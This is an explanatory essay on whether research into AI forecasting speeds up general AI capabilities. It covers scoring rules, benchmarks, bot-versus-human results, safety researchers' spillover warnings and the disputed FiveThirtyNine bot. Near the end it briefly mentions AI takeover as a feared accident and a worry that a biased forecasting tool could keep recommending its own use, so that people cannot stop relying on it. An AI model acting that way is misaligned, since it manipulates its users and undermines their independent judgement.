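# Dual-use risks of AI forecasting: does better prediction advance general AI, and can forecasting benchmarks avoid it?

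## AI forecasting and the worry about general capabilities

AI forecasting is the use of AI systems to predict events, such as who will win an election or what petrol will cost next month. Most current systems build on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and give their answers as probabilities. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, work on these systems because they hope better forecasts will lead to better decisions, including decisions about AI. But predicting events well requires knowledge, reasoning and research skill, which also make an AI system more capable at nearly everything else. Safety researchers raised the worry in 2022 and again in 2024 that work on forecasting could therefore advance AI in general. If they are right, forecasting projects intended to make AI safer could also bring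 its dangers sooner.

### Questions and how they resolve

Forecasting is broadly either statistical or judgemental. In statistical forecasting, an analyst fits a model to past data and extrapolates from it. In judgemental forecasting, someone reads about the case, reasons about it and estimates a probability.

When AI safety researchers talk about forecasting, they usually mean judgemental forecasting, which doesn't rely on statistics alone. For example, in spring 2026 Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems compete at forecasting, asked what the US national average price of a gallon of regular petrol would be in April. A statistician could work from past prices alone, while a judgemental forecaster would start from the same prices and then consider what in the news was about to move them. Settling a question by what happened is called its "resolution", and Metaculus resolved this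 one at $4.103, using figures from eia.gov, the site of the US Energy Information Administration. In the same tournament, Metaculus asked whether Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, which it was. There is no series of past figures for that question, so forecasters had to rely entirely on judgement.

### Scoring a probability

A single event cannot show whether a 70% forecast was right, so forecasters need a score that works over many events. The usual one is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

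Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not, which averages out at 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A bolder forecaster who says 0.9 scores 0.01 or 0.81, and averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The bold one does slightly better seven times in ten and much worse the other three. In general, someone who says *q* when the true chance is *p* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The second term disappears only when *q* equals *p*, so honesty pays. (Saying 0.5 every time also scores 0.25. In this example, overconfidence is exactly as costly as having no opinion.)

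The second term is about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the events that a forecaster puts at 90% happen only 70% of the time, she is badly calibrated. She can lower her average score from 0.25 to 0.21 by changing each 0.9 to 0.7, without learning anything about the world. Getting below 0.21 takes information and reasoning, because she has to tell the more likely events from the less likely ones. If half of the events have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance, for example, a forecaster who can tell which is which averages 0.17. The difference between these two kinds of improvement matters a good deal for the worry about general capabilities.

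Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Anyone can get a near-perfect Brier score on whether the sun will rise. Researchers therefore compare forecasters on a benchmark, which is a fixed or renewable set of questions with a scoring rule. A well-known one is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced it, describes an automatically generated and regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, none of which has a known answer when the forecasters submit. This guards against leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster before it answers, for example through a language model's training data.

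Half of ForecastBench consists of "dataset" questions, which the institute generates from time series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half consists of "market" questions, which it takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where one-off events are more common. The leaderboard converts the Brier score into a Brier Index. Epoch AI explains that 100% on this index is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

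### How a language model becomes a forecaster

An AI forecaster usually has two parts, a base model and a scaffold. The base model is a general language model, often the same one the public uses for other tasks. The scaffold is a program that has the model search, read, split up the work and combine its answers.

A scaffold can be very simple. The bots that Metaculus runs for its own comparisons mostly search the internet, put the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, have the model forecast five times, and then submit a combination of the five forecasts. Before it gives a number, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen, and one way it could fail to happen. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly.

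Commercial scaffolds do more. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) gave one from the company FutureSearch a question about a new philanthropic project: how likely is it that the rate of colds will halve by 2040? Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (copies of the model working on separate parts of the problem) and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 it answered 7%, with 212 sources. It gave roughly the reasons a careful person would: more than 200 viruses cause colds, decades of vaccine work have failed, and few people will keep up a daily nasal spray for a mild illness. A rival system estimated 8.8%. A human superforecaster (someone whose forecasts have been reliably more accurate than almost everyone else's) estimated 5 to 10%, depending on how the ambiguous wording was read. The agreement proves little on its own, and nobody will know until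 2040 whether any of them was close, but the example gives a fair idea of the work involved. Most of that work is research, and very little of it looks specific to forecasting.

A developer can also change the base model itself. In outcome-based training, the model makes forecasts, and the developer rewards it based on the forecasts' scores once the outcomes are known. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the general method of training a system by reward.

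### AI against human forecasters

In 2024, expert forecasters beat the best language model on a sample of 200 ForecastBench questions by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.001). Language models have since closed most of the gap, and possibly all of it.

The best evidence comes from Metaculus, because people and machines answer the same questions there at nearly the same time. Metaculus picks ten "Pros" for their track record and ten bots for their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are chosen. On yes-or-no questions, it takes the median forecast of each team. In spring 2026, both teams were scored on the same 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

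The score for a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. If the bots say 60% and the Pros 70%, the bots get −15 if the event happens and +29 if it does not. Zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for every season in which Metaculus has made the comparison:

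| Season | Bot team's average score against Pros | Pros ahead by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically put about 18% less probability on the actual outcome than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.25% less. Neither 2026 result proves a tie. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest lead. Individual results also differed from team results. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer, so the best individual forecasters on Metaculus's list were still human as of December 2026.

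The crowd is easier to match than the Pros. Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", a median of all its forecasters that gives more weight to recent forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026 ordinary models without specialised scaffolds were approaching the community prediction's accuracy but were still far from the Pros'. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to both people and bots, a bot came third in spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer cup still running, a bot was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with one of the companies that enter bots, but he is cautious about the result and compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

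ForecastBench results support the same conclusion, though the evidence is weaker. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including entries from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had estimated the gap at about a year of progress and projected parity for November 2026.

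The July result has two problems. The first is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares new systems with old human forecasts on different questions and adjusts statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The second problem is that forecasters are given the current market price with each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard as of 11 August and, after allowing for the number of tests, found none that demonstrably beat that price. The superforecaster median did not beat it either. A system can therefore score well on this half of the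 questions by copying the price, so parity with superforecasters there is weak evidence of skill.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (19 November 2026), Alexander writes that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus numbers support "equal" for teams but do not yet establish "beat". He also notes that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions (if one party wins, how likely is a crash?) about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. He adds that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, within the year.

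Alexander adds that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. So companies trying to build better general models have produced good forecasters more or less as a by-product. The worry is that work on better forecasting could also advance general AI.

### General capabilities and spillover

The vocabulary for that worry comes largely from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for researchers who want their work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. In the guide, "general capabilities" means things like a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems and its ability to make a series of decisions in typical environments. The term does not mean skill at every task a mathematician could define, since no system has that.

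Hendrycks and Mazeika then describe a graph with general capabilities on one axis and some measure of safety on the other. A researcher who wants to improve on model A's safety score could build model B, which is safer but no more capable, or model C, which is both safer and more capable. B and C may score equally well on safety, but C is also a more intelligent system, which might help people avoid disasters or help someone cause one. They call this spillover, a gain in general capabilities caused by work aimed at something else, a "capabilities externality". They argue that such gains make the net effect on safety unclear, though they don't say the gains are bad in themselves. They also argue that a safety researcher should be able to show an improvement beyond what ordinary progress in AI would have brought.

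Forecasting is hard to place in this framework. Hendrycks and Mazeika count poor "epistemics", meaning a society's or an institution's poor understanding of what is true, among the risks that safety research should reduce, and good forecasts would presumably help. But when they discuss truthfulness, a related goal, they split it into accuracy, calibration and honesty. They warn that raising accuracy "clearly advances general capabilities" and recommend work on calibration and honesty instead.

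The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration. A team that gets a model to forecast 0.7 instead of 0.9 has lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.21 and has built something like model B. A team that gets the model to distinguish the 90% events from the 50% events has lowered it further, to 0.17, and may well have built model C, depending on what the model learned. The gain may be limited to forecasting if the model learned the habits of one statistical agency or the usual fate of one kind of bill in Congress, but it probably extends further if the model got better at weighing conflicting evidence.

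Hendrycks and Mazeika's remedy is to measure both how far a method advances the safety goal and how far it can raise scores on tests of general ability. The second measurement has to cover more than the model the researcher is studying. Training a model to forecast might make that model better at other tasks, while a scaffold, training set or benchmark might instead have its effect when other developers use it to improve their own models. Large companies already spend enormous sums on general capabilities, so a gain they would have made in the same month without any help hardly counts.

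Does work on forecasting advance general AI capabilities beyond what AI companies would have achieved anyway? And can someone build a forecasting benchmark that contributes little to such advances but still measures something worth knowing?

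## The case that forecasting research speeds up general AI

Some of the first people to publish this worry were building a forecasting benchmark. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a collection of forecasting questions for training and testing language models. In an appendix, the team acknowledged that better AI forecasting might advance AI in general, and advised safety researchers to give up work on forecasting if that proved hard to avoid.

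### Autocast

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark from 6,707 questions in three public forecasting tournaments. One question was whether a Tesla car would demonstrate full autonomy before the end of 2021. More than half of the questions had already resolved when the benchmark came out. To keep the answers from leaking to the models, the team trained them on questions from before mid-2021, tested them on later ones, and let them read only news from before each question closed. The news came from a date-sorted archive of more than 200 gigabytes of articles.

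On true/false questions, where guessing gets 50%, the best model got 65% right and the human crowd got 92%, based on the crowd's last forecast before each question closed, when forecasters knew the most. The same kind of model got only 60% when it had no news to read. These scores are out of date, since teams of bots have roughly caught up with professional forecasters, but the sources of the gains still matter. Larger models did better, and so did models that could look things up, and neither improvement is specific to forecasting.

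### The risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide includes an existential risk questionnaire called an "x-risk sheet". Its 15 questions help researchers work out whether a project makes an AI catastrophe more or less likely. Zou and colleagues filled one in for Autocast.

The team addressed how its work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. It answered that forecasting could help institutions make better decisions, but that "making AI systems better at forecasting could potentially improve general capabilities". It called the relation between the two "currently unclear".

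They hoped spillover would be small for two reasons. First, IQ is a poor predictor of forecasting ability at the extremes, which suggested to them that forecasting is a specific skill. Second, they proposed that researchers could engineer better forecasting systems without changing the model's "general representations", the internal features that a model learns in training and uses for every task. In today's terms, this means improving the scaffold and leaving the base model as it is.

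If spillover is hard to avoid even when researchers only engineer forecasting systems, "we would suggest that safety researchers stop working on this problem".

Researchers must also use the sheet to argue against their own project. In that part, the team wrote that forecasting could improve general capabilities "or at least the raw power of AI systems", and quoted the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun's slogan that "prediction is the essence of intelligence". They gave no mechanism and no evidence beyond the slogan, so their answer gives a reason someone might worry but doesn't show how likely the problem is.

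The remaining questions on capabilities are tick-boxes. Zou and colleagues ticked the one for work that facilitates research towards general prediction, reasoning, planning, "researching" or a long list of similar abilities. They left two others blank, one for tasks that ordinary capabilities research has already taken up and one for skills that general cognitive ability strongly predicts. No single answer settles the matter, according to the sheet's instructions, but leaving the box about ordinary capabilities research blank would be harder to defend today. Few people in machine learning worked on forecasting in 2022, but by 2025 *LLM-as-a-Prophet* was recommending it as "a rigorous testbed for evaluating advanced model intelligence".

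The team also acknowledged limits to the benefit. Forecasting tournaments refine the probabilities of events that people already think to ask about, mostly those between about 5% and 95%. They do little for very rare disasters or for dangers nobody has considered. A leader might also use an uncertain forecast as an excuse to wait, or treat a 3% risk as zero. These limits strengthen the case for caution, because a smaller benefit justifies less spillover into general AI.

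Versions of the stop condition appear elsewhere in the same authors' work. In a post in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author wrote that forecasting work "should be discouraged" if it appears to feed general capabilities, and applied the rule to every new area of safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the area "tentative" for the same reason. This was a considered position, but it is hard to apply. None of these texts specifies how much spillover should end the work. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend testing whether a method raises general ability, yet Zou and colleagues reported no such test for Autocast. The advice also applies only to safety researchers, and if they stopped, AI companies and other academics could continue the work.

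### The 2024 warning

In early 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a forecasting system that searched the news and came close to the accuracy of the human crowd. *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, a newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, covered the result that March. The center welcomed the work because reliable forecasts could help policymakers manage the arrival of advanced AI. It added that forecasting can contribute to general capabilities, and quoted LeCun again.

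The center advised developing "forecasting-specific datasets, benchmarks, and methodologies" that do not help in other domains. This goes further than the 2022 proposal, in which Zou and colleagues wanted researchers only to leave the general model alone. The center did not explain how to build such a benchmark, and it did not repeat the advice to stop.

Even people close to the center do not always repeat the warning. The ML Safety Newsletter's *Prophet Arena*, a later item on the center's website, covered a benchmark of live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. It reported that most models had better calibration and profits than the average human on Kalshi, and it mentioned only benefits, such as preparing for pandemics, when explaining why this matters. A short news item can leave out a caveat for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of a change of mind.

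### Why capability gains are a mixed good

Hendrycks and Mazeika regard capability gains as a mixed good because intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. They compare AI systems with people, who can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. In an example close to forecasting, they say that improving an AI agent's "world model", its internal picture of how the world works, makes the agent less likely to do harm by accident but more capable in general, including of doing harm on purpose.

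Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that even if the effects are mixed, safety researchers should avoid capability gains rather than ignore them, because capabilities are "obviously not neglected". Many people already work on capabilities, while hardly anyone works on many safety problems. Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study certain safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that these researchers can let the rest of the field build those systems and use them afterwards.

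That reply applies well to forecasting. If Alexander is right that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, anyone who wants a good AI forecaster can have one fairly soon without doing any forecasting research.

But the point about neglect also works against the cautious view. If so many people are advancing capabilities that one more researcher would make little difference, the same is true of a researcher who advances them by accident. People who hold the cautious view need some reason to think that forecasting research gives AI companies something they would not soon have found for themselves.

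### Accuracy and calibration

Hendrycks and Mazeika count accuracy as a capability because ordinary AI research already aims to make models right on typical tasks. They point out that adjusting a finished model's probabilities to improve its calibration leaves its accuracy and internal representations unchanged. Honesty, meaning that a model asserts only what it holds to be true, doesn't require new knowledge either.

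Autocast gives a small example of a model's confidence becoming much better calibrated without its answers becoming more accurate. A model trained on outcomes alone had a calibration error of 40%, compared with 8% for the human crowd. Another model, trained to match a mixture of the outcome and the crowd's daily forecasts, had an error of 17%. The largest version of this second model got 63% of true/false questions right, compared with 65% for the first.

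In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated how strongly two measures of calibration correlated with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, across chat models. The correlation was only 20.1% for a pure measure of calibration error, but 95.5% for the Brier score. The results were similar for image-recognition models, at 15.2% and 98.5%.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A change in the score can reflect calibration when researchers adjust a single model's probabilities, but differences in accuracy dominate when they compare different models. Forecasting benchmarks usually compare different models, and many use the Brier score, so by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard these benchmarks largely rank models by capability. The same is true of Autocast's main results, which Zou and colleagues reported as plain accuracy.

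This evidence has limits. MMLU questions have known answers, so answering them isn't forecasting. Calibration also isn't wholly separate from capability. When Zou and colleagues trained models to give ranges for numerical answers, the calibration error fell from 19.1 for the smallest model to 13.5 for the largest. Most importantly, Ren and colleagues' correlations show that more capable models get better Brier scores, but they don't show that work on improving Brier scores will produce more capable models.

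### Four routes for spillover

The cautious texts say that forecasting can contribute to general capabilities, but they barely explain how. It could happen in at least four ways, and a precaution against one may not work against the others.

The most direct way forecasting research could speed up general AI is by training skills that carry over to other tasks. Whatever a base model learns in outcome-based training remains available for its other uses. If it learns to weigh conflicting reports about an election, it may also get better at weighing conflicting medical studies. The training material is also unusually plentiful. Zou and colleagues point out that developers need only the resolutions, not human forecasts, so new material arrives every day and human skill doesn't limit how good the model can get. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies reinforcement learning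 to forecasting in this way. It compares the prospects with mathematics and coding, where models already outperform people on some exam-style problems, and suggests that models trained to forecast may think of possibilities that humans miss.

Forecasting research could also speed up general AI by producing reusable tools. A scaffold that finds good sources, reads them and combines the evidence would be useful to a lawyer or a scientist. The 2022 proposal to engineer systems and leave the model alone doesn't address such tools, since it guards only against skills trained into the model. The long list beside the box that Zou and colleagues ticked includes "models accessing the internet", and providing that access is much of a forecasting scaffold's purpose. However, Autocast drew on general AI far more than it contributed to it. The team built its best systems from existing language models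 and existing methods for retrieving and reading documents. If forecasting researchers mostly assemble tools that others have made, their work will add little to general AI.

A benchmark can also matter because it gives developers a target, even if its builders never train a model. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and "spur large community research efforts". Safety researchers build benchmarks for this reason, but benchmarks spur capabilities research just as well. Autocast became the basis of a prize contest with money from the Center for AI Safety. A participant asked on the contest's forum where the money came from (hrosspet 2022, *Source of funding*). The organisers replied in January 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, might want to turn the contest into one at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, "to promote model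 development". They may have meant only forecasting models, but in practice these are general models with some adaptation.

Developers of general models have their own reasons to want such a target. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which introduced Prophet Arena, notes that models are reaching the top of many established benchmarks and have often seen the answers in training. Models can't have seen the answers to questions about the future, and those questions resolve objectively. This makes forecasting a fair test, and therefore attractive to a company that is running out of hard tests for its next model.

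The last route is better planning by AI agents. An agent choosing between actions needs to predict what each would lead to, so a better forecaster could be a better planner. Forecasting skill doesn't have to transfer to other kinds of task for this to happen, because the agent uses it directly. Zou and colleagues accepted this in their risk sheet, writing that research on predicting events leads "consequently toward improved planning". They expected the largest improvements in predictions that help prevent catastrophe, such as forecasts of international conflict. However, tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, while a planner needs to predict what would happen if it took a particular action. AI systems do worse on conditional questions, which suggests that skill at the first kind of prediction doesn't guarantee skill at the second.

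### The argument in premises

Put together, the cautious argument has five premises, and a different kind of evidence bears on each:

| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. Forecasting world events uses the kind of prediction that is central to intelligence. | Does the theoretical link between prediction and intelligence cover forecasting? |
| 2. AI systems forecast well largely because they are capable in general. | Does forecasting skill track general capability from one system to the next? |
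| 3. Training a model to forecast improves its other abilities. | Do such models score higher on tests that have nothing to do with forecasting? |
| 4. Forecasting research brings general progress sooner than it would have come anyway. | Do AI developers use its methods, tools and benchmarks, and would they otherwise have lacked them? |
| 5. The harm from faster progress outweighs the good that better forecasts do. | How much do better forecasts improve decisions, and can researchers get them with less spillover? |

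The first two premises are reasons to expect spillover, but it could happen without them. Even if forecasting were a narrow skill, a forecasting team might write a search tool that every AI company wanted. The premises also don't prove that spillover happens. General ability could explain nearly all the differences between AI forecasters simply because better general models make better forecasters, even if forecasting research did nothing to improve general models.

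The third premise matters mainly for trained skills, and even there it isn't sufficient. A university group could train a small model to forecast and find that it also improved at law and medicine, but the work would still have no effect on general AI if no leading developer adopted the method or if all of them already used something better. The fourth premise is therefore the most important to the argument. It is also the hardest to test, because it depends on what AI companies would have done without the research.

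Fifth, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and ask only the more cautious ones to avoid capability gains altogether. By that standard, a forecasting project could speed up general AI a little and still be worth doing if its forecasts helped governments avoid a war.

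## The case for improving AI forecasting

Many people want better AI forecasters even if the work might speed up general AI. Some think good forecasts would help society handle advanced AI, so they want AI systems to become good at forecasting before they become good at more dangerous things. Others hope that learning to forecast will make models more intelligent in general, which is the spillover that cautious researchers fear. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argues that an AI system that only predicts would be safer than the agents companies are building now.

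### Understanding before building

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very capable AI, Lukas Finnveden argues for making forecasting a safety priority. Finnveden distinguishes AI that helps people understand the world from AI that helps them build new technology. Understanding includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building includes coding, AI research, biological research and robotics.

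He suspects, but is not confident, that the world is safer if people's understanding stays ahead of what they build. New technology can cause accidents, and the accident he fears most is AI systems taking over. People can also misuse technology, for example to make biological weapons. Better understanding could help people foresee such dangers.

Finnveden cares most about the decisions of AI companies and governments. Hardly anyone powerful wants AI to take over, so he regards most of the risk as "unforced errors" by people who underestimate it. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about a takeover, his estimate of its probability would more than halve. This is a personal judgement, and it depends on what people believe. Accurate AI forecasts might not change those beliefs, because company leaders can ignore them.

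Timing matters because the most dangerous decisions may come when AI can first do most human work. Finnveden can imagine AI companies then using their best models almost entirely for technical research and neglecting strategic advice. He wants them to see early what AI advice could do, so that they prepare for it. An early start would also give AI forecasters time to build a track record. And people may accept a new method more readily before they learn that its results contradict their views.

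Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasters. If so, neglecting forecasting would delay progress in it by perhaps half a year. That delay could still be harmful in a period when a few months make a big difference.

Some supporters add that the forecasts should be public. Suppose an AI company plans to race its rivals because it thinks they would be more careless with very powerful AI. A good forecast of how the last stage of that race would go might persuade the company to give up the plan. But its leaders have staked their reputations on the plan and may never ask for such a forecast. They would find a prominent public one hard to avoid.

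To answer questions like this, an AI system would have to carry out a research project, collecting data, studying the people involved and checking disputed claims. So the most helpful forecasts may require the same systems that are most useful for everything else.

### Whether understanding can advance separately

Finnveden's argument only works if developers can speed up understanding without speeding up building to the same degree. He gives four reasons to think they can. Building technology usually provides better feedback, since a program either runs or doesn't. It is also better suited to precise mathematical models. It divides more easily into specialised parts, while understanding requires someone to combine a lot of messy information from different fields. And political bias is a bigger problem in understanding. Finnveden grants that all four have exceptions but thinks they hold often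 enough that understanding and building need different methods.

Forecasting is one of the exceptions. It has by far the best feedback of his four examples of understanding, because a scoring rule can grade each forecast once the outcome is known. This makes forecasting easy to train, and developers can train it much as they train coding and mathematics. Philosophy fits his distinction better, but nobody knows how to score it.

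Developers also lack timely feedback on the forecasts with the highest stakes, because they can't wait for the answers to questions more than a year ahead. For questions about the next few days, Finnveden expects AI systems to write, answer and resolve enormous numbers of questions from the news. He suggests using questions one to twelve months ahead to learn which kinds of argument tend to lead to accurate forecasts, and then applying those lessons to longer-range questions. People would have to be able to understand the lessons, such as how far to trust an argument from analogy. Until someone shows that this works, better scores on questions about the next month are only weak evidence that a system will give better advice about the next decade.

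Decision-makers may also ignore good AI forecasts. Finnveden notes that judgemental forecasting by humans has never been widely adopted. He guesses that its techniques help, but not enough for a good forecaster without professional experience to outcompete the professionals, and that professions change slowly. He expects AI forecasting to be adopted more easily, because AI developers already measure everything and AI will eventually have large advantages over human experts. Even so, he is only "somewhat" in favour of building demonstrations to get people's attention, since decision-makers may judge AI by their general impression of how clever it is.

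### Spillover and wasted effort

Finnveden worries mainly that technical work on forecasting will be wasted. Many techniques stop mattering when developers train larger models with more computing power, a pattern that AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". Companies with far more money will also do some of the work themselves, such as making agents that can carry out longer tasks. He therefore recommends projects that make use of growing computing power and that companies have little reason to pursue.

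His favourites include forecasting benchmarks and software that writes and resolves questions automatically. He also wants researchers to work out how to date old documents reliably, so that they could train a model only on text from before a given year and test it on later events.

The longest tests would hide a century or more of history. There isn't enough old text for these, so researchers would need to train models mostly on text written by other models. Finnveden advises against working on that because it "would be very useful for AI capabilities", so he expects capabilities researchers to do it without help. His advice resembles the Center for AI Safety's caution, but his reason is different.

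Both kinds of reasoning rule out that project, but they don't always lead to the same conclusion. A method that companies neglect easily passes Finnveden's test, but if it turns out to improve general AI, the research will have given it to companies sooner than they would otherwise have had it. Research on methods that companies are already pursuing does little extra harm, even though it fails his test. His rule for avoiding waste can therefore lead researchers towards the projects whose side effects matter most.

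Automatic question-writing shows how work on forecasting could advance general AI. Finnveden recommended it in 2024, partly because it would supply plenty of training data for forecasting. In 2025 a team used the same general idea to train a model and hoped for gains in general intelligence. Finnveden didn't necessarily cause this, since others could easily have thought of the idea. He also likes benchmarks because they can inspire people to try to beat them for years, but those people can include developers of general models.

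Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* updates the earlier argument, starting from the fact that AI systems do more and more of the work of developing AI tools. Anyone who can pay for enough computing power may soon be able to build strong tools for finding the truth quickly. The order in which different abilities arrive might then matter a great deal, which is a reason to invest early.

But forecasting needs that investment less than most of the alternatives. Forethought expects automated research to improve it without much trouble, because forecasts can be scored against outcomes. Investors are probably already interested, and a good track record will attract users. The remaining needs mostly concern data, such as models trained only on text from before a strict cutoff date. Anyone persuaded by the timing argument might therefore do better to work on questions whose answers are hard to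 check.

Better AI forecasting would bring dangers even if it did nothing to advance general AI. Forethought worries that people could come to trust a mediocre or biased tool and then be unable to stop relying on it, because the tool keeps recommending its own use. It also worries that whoever has the best tools could turn better information into money or political power, and use that to stay ahead.

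### FiveThirtyNine

The Center for AI Safety tried to speed up the adoption of AI forecasting in September 2024, six months after warning about spillover in its newsletter. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine, which gave a probability for any question a user typed in. Hendrycks was on the team.

The bot was a scaffold around GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI. It searched for news and opinion articles, summarised the facts, and listed and weighed reasons for and against. It then corrected for the tendency of news to be negative and sensational, and checked its first estimate before giving a final one. The team did not train the model.

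Phan and colleagues tested the bot on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, allowing it only articles from before a cutoff date. They reported 87.7% accuracy, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They called the bot "superhuman" because it matched the crowd and crowds beat nearly every individual. Even on these figures, the bot had no clear lead over the crowd, since the 0.7-point difference is half the margin of error.

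The bot's Brier score, however, was initially 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's analyses and other research. The bot moved ahead, with 0.0934, only after Platt scaling, a standard way to recalibrate probabilities. Platt scaling converts each probability into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies that by one constant, adds another and converts the result back to a probability. For example, if the multiplier is 1.5 and the added constant is zero, 70% becomes 78%. The team did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts, so the comparison was uneven. Platt scaling also added no knowledge or reasoning, so it is the harmless kind of improvement by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard.

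A more serious objection was that answers might have leaked into the test. In the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming* on the forum LessWrong, one reader searched Google for an example question from the announcement, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. He later found that the bot's code checked for tags showing when an article had last changed, but he doubted that such tags were reliable. Even unaltered articles can leak answers, because a search engine may rank articles higher if they proved right.

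The team had also assumed that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023. Danny Halawi, one of the researchers behind the Berkeley forecasting system, pointed out that the model had information about Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, which was the subject of a Metaculus question. Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, about halfway between the crowd's 0.141 and the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%. The test was informal, and one reader wanted someone else to check it before trusting it.

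Users found plainer mistakes. The bot gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30% before 2040, although anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. It also gave a 15% chance that two Californian teams would meet in the 2025 NBA Finals, which is impossible because all the Californian teams play in the same conference and each conference sends one team.

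The claim that FiveThirtyNine was superhuman doesn't hold up, and other forecasting organisations rejected it too. Metaculus's *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* called the bot's methodology "highly contested" and maintained that AI did not yet match experienced forecasters. Metaculus also offered to cover the bot's running costs if the team entered it in a live tournament, where answers can't leak. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* grouped the team's report with three other 2024 papers that it considered misleading. FutureSearch admitted that it had an interest in the matter, because much of its own work would be obsolete if such a simple bot could beat people. But Metaculus's live comparisons from 2024, in which its professional forecasters finished ahead of the best bots, support the same conclusion.

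### The centre's warning and its bot

The bot is hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Safety's March advice to keep forecasting methods from helping in other domains. In September, Phan and colleagues hoped that bots like theirs "will be quickly integrated into frontier AI models", meaning the most capable general models. They listed limitations that included people trusting the bot too much, neglecting unlikely disasters and making forecasts come true by believing them, but they did not list the risk of advancing AI in other domains.

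About a day after the launch, Hendrycks explained his aims in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. He said he had expected the Berkeley result to change how people made forecasts, but hardly anyone had noticed it. FiveThirtyNine was "just a demo" to get people's attention, and its technical report took about an hour to write. Its main purpose was to get companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to add forecasting to their products.

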